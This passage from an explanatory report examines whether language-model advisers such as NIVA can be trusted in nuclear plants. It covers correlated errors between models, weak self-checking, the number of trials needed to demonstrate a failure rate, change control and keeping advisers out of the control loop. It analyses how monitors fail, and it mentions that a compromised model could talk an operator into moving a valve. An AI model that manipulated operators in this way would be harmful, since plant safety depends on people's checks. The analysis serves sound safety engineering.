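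Using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. It also found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Neither company had announced any direct link between them, so a buyer who chose them as separate checkers would have had no public warning of the overlap.

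Engineering standards define independence largely by organisation. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that two organisations could meet all three conditions but use the same underlying model and so share its blind spots. It concludes that engineers must measure independence on the actual pair of models.

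Asking a model to check its own work is weaker still. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical image questions. Each model judged wrong answers from all six with the source hidden, and models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

Repeating the check soon stops helping. Suppose that a model can never detect one error in ten, and catches 90 percent of the rest on each check. One check misses 19 percent of all errors, two miss 10.9 percent and three miss 10.1 percent, and no number of checks can bring the figure below 10 percent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this limit mathematically and concludes that engineers must evaluate a checker on errors that the adviser really makes. A checker may do well on errors that a tester invented and still miss the adviser's own.

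Designers can remove some causes of errors shared by an adviser and its reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists four kinds of separation: the reviewing model should not see the conversation that produced the advice, remember earlier reviews of that advice, or be subordinate to the adviser, and it should be a different model. The paper adds that using a different model does not guarantee different errors.

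The case for calling a conventional monitor independent is much stronger, because it reads instruments and applies equations instead of interpreting text. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) calls such safeguards "guardian angels" and gives a reactor's protection system and its emergency diesel generators as examples. Such a safeguard can protect a plant from a bad pump setting, but NIVA's answers contain nothing it can measure.

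The independent check on NIVA therefore has to be a person who reads the original documents. Plants often have one engineer prepare a piece of work and another verify it. If both ask NIVA the same question and neither opens the source, the second engineer's verification is not independent of the first engineer's work.

### Demonstrated reliability

Safety cases need evidence of how often a component fails. If a component has a failure rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a perfect run, at 95 percent confidence:

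highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, notes that AI engineers may speak of 94 percent correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. An adviser that is wrong 6 percent of the time fails at about 60,000 times that rate.

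Three million trials are impractical for most advisers. One that made a recommendation every five minutes, as Google's cooling system does, would need more than 28 years to complete them. Adelard notes that people usually have to write the expected answer or review the output. At five minutes each, reviewing three million answers would take 250,000 hours. Using another language model to mark the answers would bring back the shared errors. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

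The trials must also resemble the work, because three million questions from quiet days would show little about the quality of advice during an accident. With ordinary software, engineers can test the boundary values and rely on predictable behaviour between them. Adelard warns that AI components can fail far from any obvious boundary, so a language model that answers a question correctly may fail when the same question is worded differently. Engineers cannot rely on the model's own confidence score to detect these failures, because Adelard finds little evidence that such scores match the real chance of being right.

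Exams have the same limitation on a smaller scale. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests AI on an exam designed for people. The written part for reactor operators has 75 questions, so a model with a perfect score could still plausibly have an error rate of up to 4 percent. The NRC accepts a short exam for people because candidates must also train for the job and pass an operating test, and they then work in a crew. A language model that passes the written part has met only that part of the requirement.

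Engineers can avoid requiring a one-in-a-million failure rate from the adviser alone by splitting the requirement between the adviser and a monitor. If the adviser gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 recommendations, and the monitor misses one dangerous recommendation in 1,000, dangerous advice gets through once in a million. Testing each with 3,000 trials would seem to be enough to support both rates.

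However, engineers have to test the monitor on the adviser's real errors. An adviser that makes one dangerous error in 1,000 recommendations would have to make three million recommendations to produce 3,000 such errors. Splitting the safety claim between two language models therefore saves almost no testing. The split works if engineers can prove that the monitor catches every action beyond the limit, because a proof also covers errors that no test has produced. They can prove this for a simple monitor with a sound model of the plant. The safety claim then rests on the conventional monitor, an arrangement that Bye also considers possible.

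A language model can still meet a modest target. A plant could mark 3,000 answers from NIVA in about 250 hours, and if none were seriously wrong, it could claim fewer than one serious error per 1,000 answers to similar questions. That error rate may be good enough for finding documents that an engineer will then read.

### Change control

A test result applies only to the version that engineers tested. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, a US nuclear plant may alter equipment or procedures described in its safety report without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only if the change meets a set of criteria. For example, the change must not raise the frequency of a known accident by more than a minimal amount, or make a new type of accident possible. To apply these criteria, engineers have to predict what the change will do.

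For AI, Adelard considers such predictions infeasible in all but the simplest cases. Retraining changes a model's behaviour everywhere, including on inputs unrelated to the fault the developer wanted to fix. Even reordering the same training data can produce a noticeably different model. Adelard expects that any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process will probably require complete revalidation.

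A new version of a model can have a better average score and still fail on questions that the old version answered correctly. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong and the new version gets 40 wrong. If only 20 of the errors are the same, the new version fails on 20 questions that the old one answered correctly. Staff who have learned where the old version was weak will not expect those failures.

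The FDA offers makers of AI medical devices a more flexible route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. It also assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This suits a company that plans to retrain a scan reader every year on images from more hospitals, but works less well for one that builds on somebody else's general-purpose language model, because that company may not know what the next version will change.

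A language-model adviser's answers can also change when nobody touches the model, because they depend on its written instructions, the software that searches for documents, and the documents themselves. If the NRC revises a guide and NIVA's library still holds the old edition, or holds both, the answer may be wrong even though the code hasn't changed. Change control therefore has to cover all of these parts as well as the model, and somebody has to record which version of each was used for each answer.

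The most practical remedy is to freeze a version and replace it only after the new one has passed the same tests. A plant can do this most easily if it can keep its own copy of the model. Atomic Canyon has published FERMI, the models that find documents for NIVA, so a plant could keep a fixed copy of that part of NIVA. If a model runs on a vendor's servers, the plant needs a contract that forbids unannounced updates and requires enough notice before the vendor retires a version.

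Retesting each new version of a language model is practical when the claim being tested is modest. If a plant adopted four new versions a year and marked 3,000 answers for each, the marking would take about 1,000 hours a year. A stronger claim that required three million answers per version would take about a million hours a year. The proof of a conventional monitor can stay valid through all four updates, but it covers only advice in a form the monitor can process.

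### Keeping the adviser out of the control loop

When engineers cannot show that a component is reliable, they can use it where its failures do little harm. Bye distinguishes uses inside the control loop from those outside it. The loop is everything that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. A tool that helps engineers search past events is outside the loop. The engineers have time to check its results, and Bye sees no regulatory concern in such use. If the same tool gave live advice to the control room, it would be inside the loop, and Bye would hold it to the same standards as any other advisory system there.

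Whether a tool is inside the loop therefore depends on who uses it and when. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and aims to start a pilot in late 2026. An engineer who uses it to plan next week's repair is outside the loop, but an operator who asks it why pressure is rising is inside, even if the software and the question are the same. A plant that relies on this separation needs a rule about where staff may use the assistant and a way to check whether they follow it.

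Work outside the loop can still affect safety later. Bye points to maintenance errors that leave a hidden fault in the plant. If an assistant gave the wrong opening pressure for a safety valve and nobody checked it, the valve might stay wrongly set for months until the plant needed it. Offline use protects against such mistakes mainly by giving the engineer plenty of time to catch them, but that time helps only if checking the source is part of the job.

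Government guidance on industrial control follows similar reasoning. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The agencies ask operators to understand AI's risks, use it only where there is a good case for it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. They strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in.

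A one-way connection prevents an AI model, or an attacker who has taken it over, from moving a valve directly, but the model could still persuade an operator to move it. An AI adviser therefore needs the cybersecurity barrier and checks on its recommendations to work together.

Some researchers are already designing language-model systems for use inside the loop. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes one that supports crews as they follow procedures in digital nuclear control rooms. It uses language models to write code for a simulated operator, which runs alongside the real one and helps estimate how likely human error is. The developers still plan to test it in long simulator campaigns with active crews.

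Simulator trials could show whether crews find the system's help useful and whether they notice when it is wrong. They could provide much less evidence about rare failures. If a crew completed 60 sessions without the system giving dangerous advice, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one dangerous session in 20.
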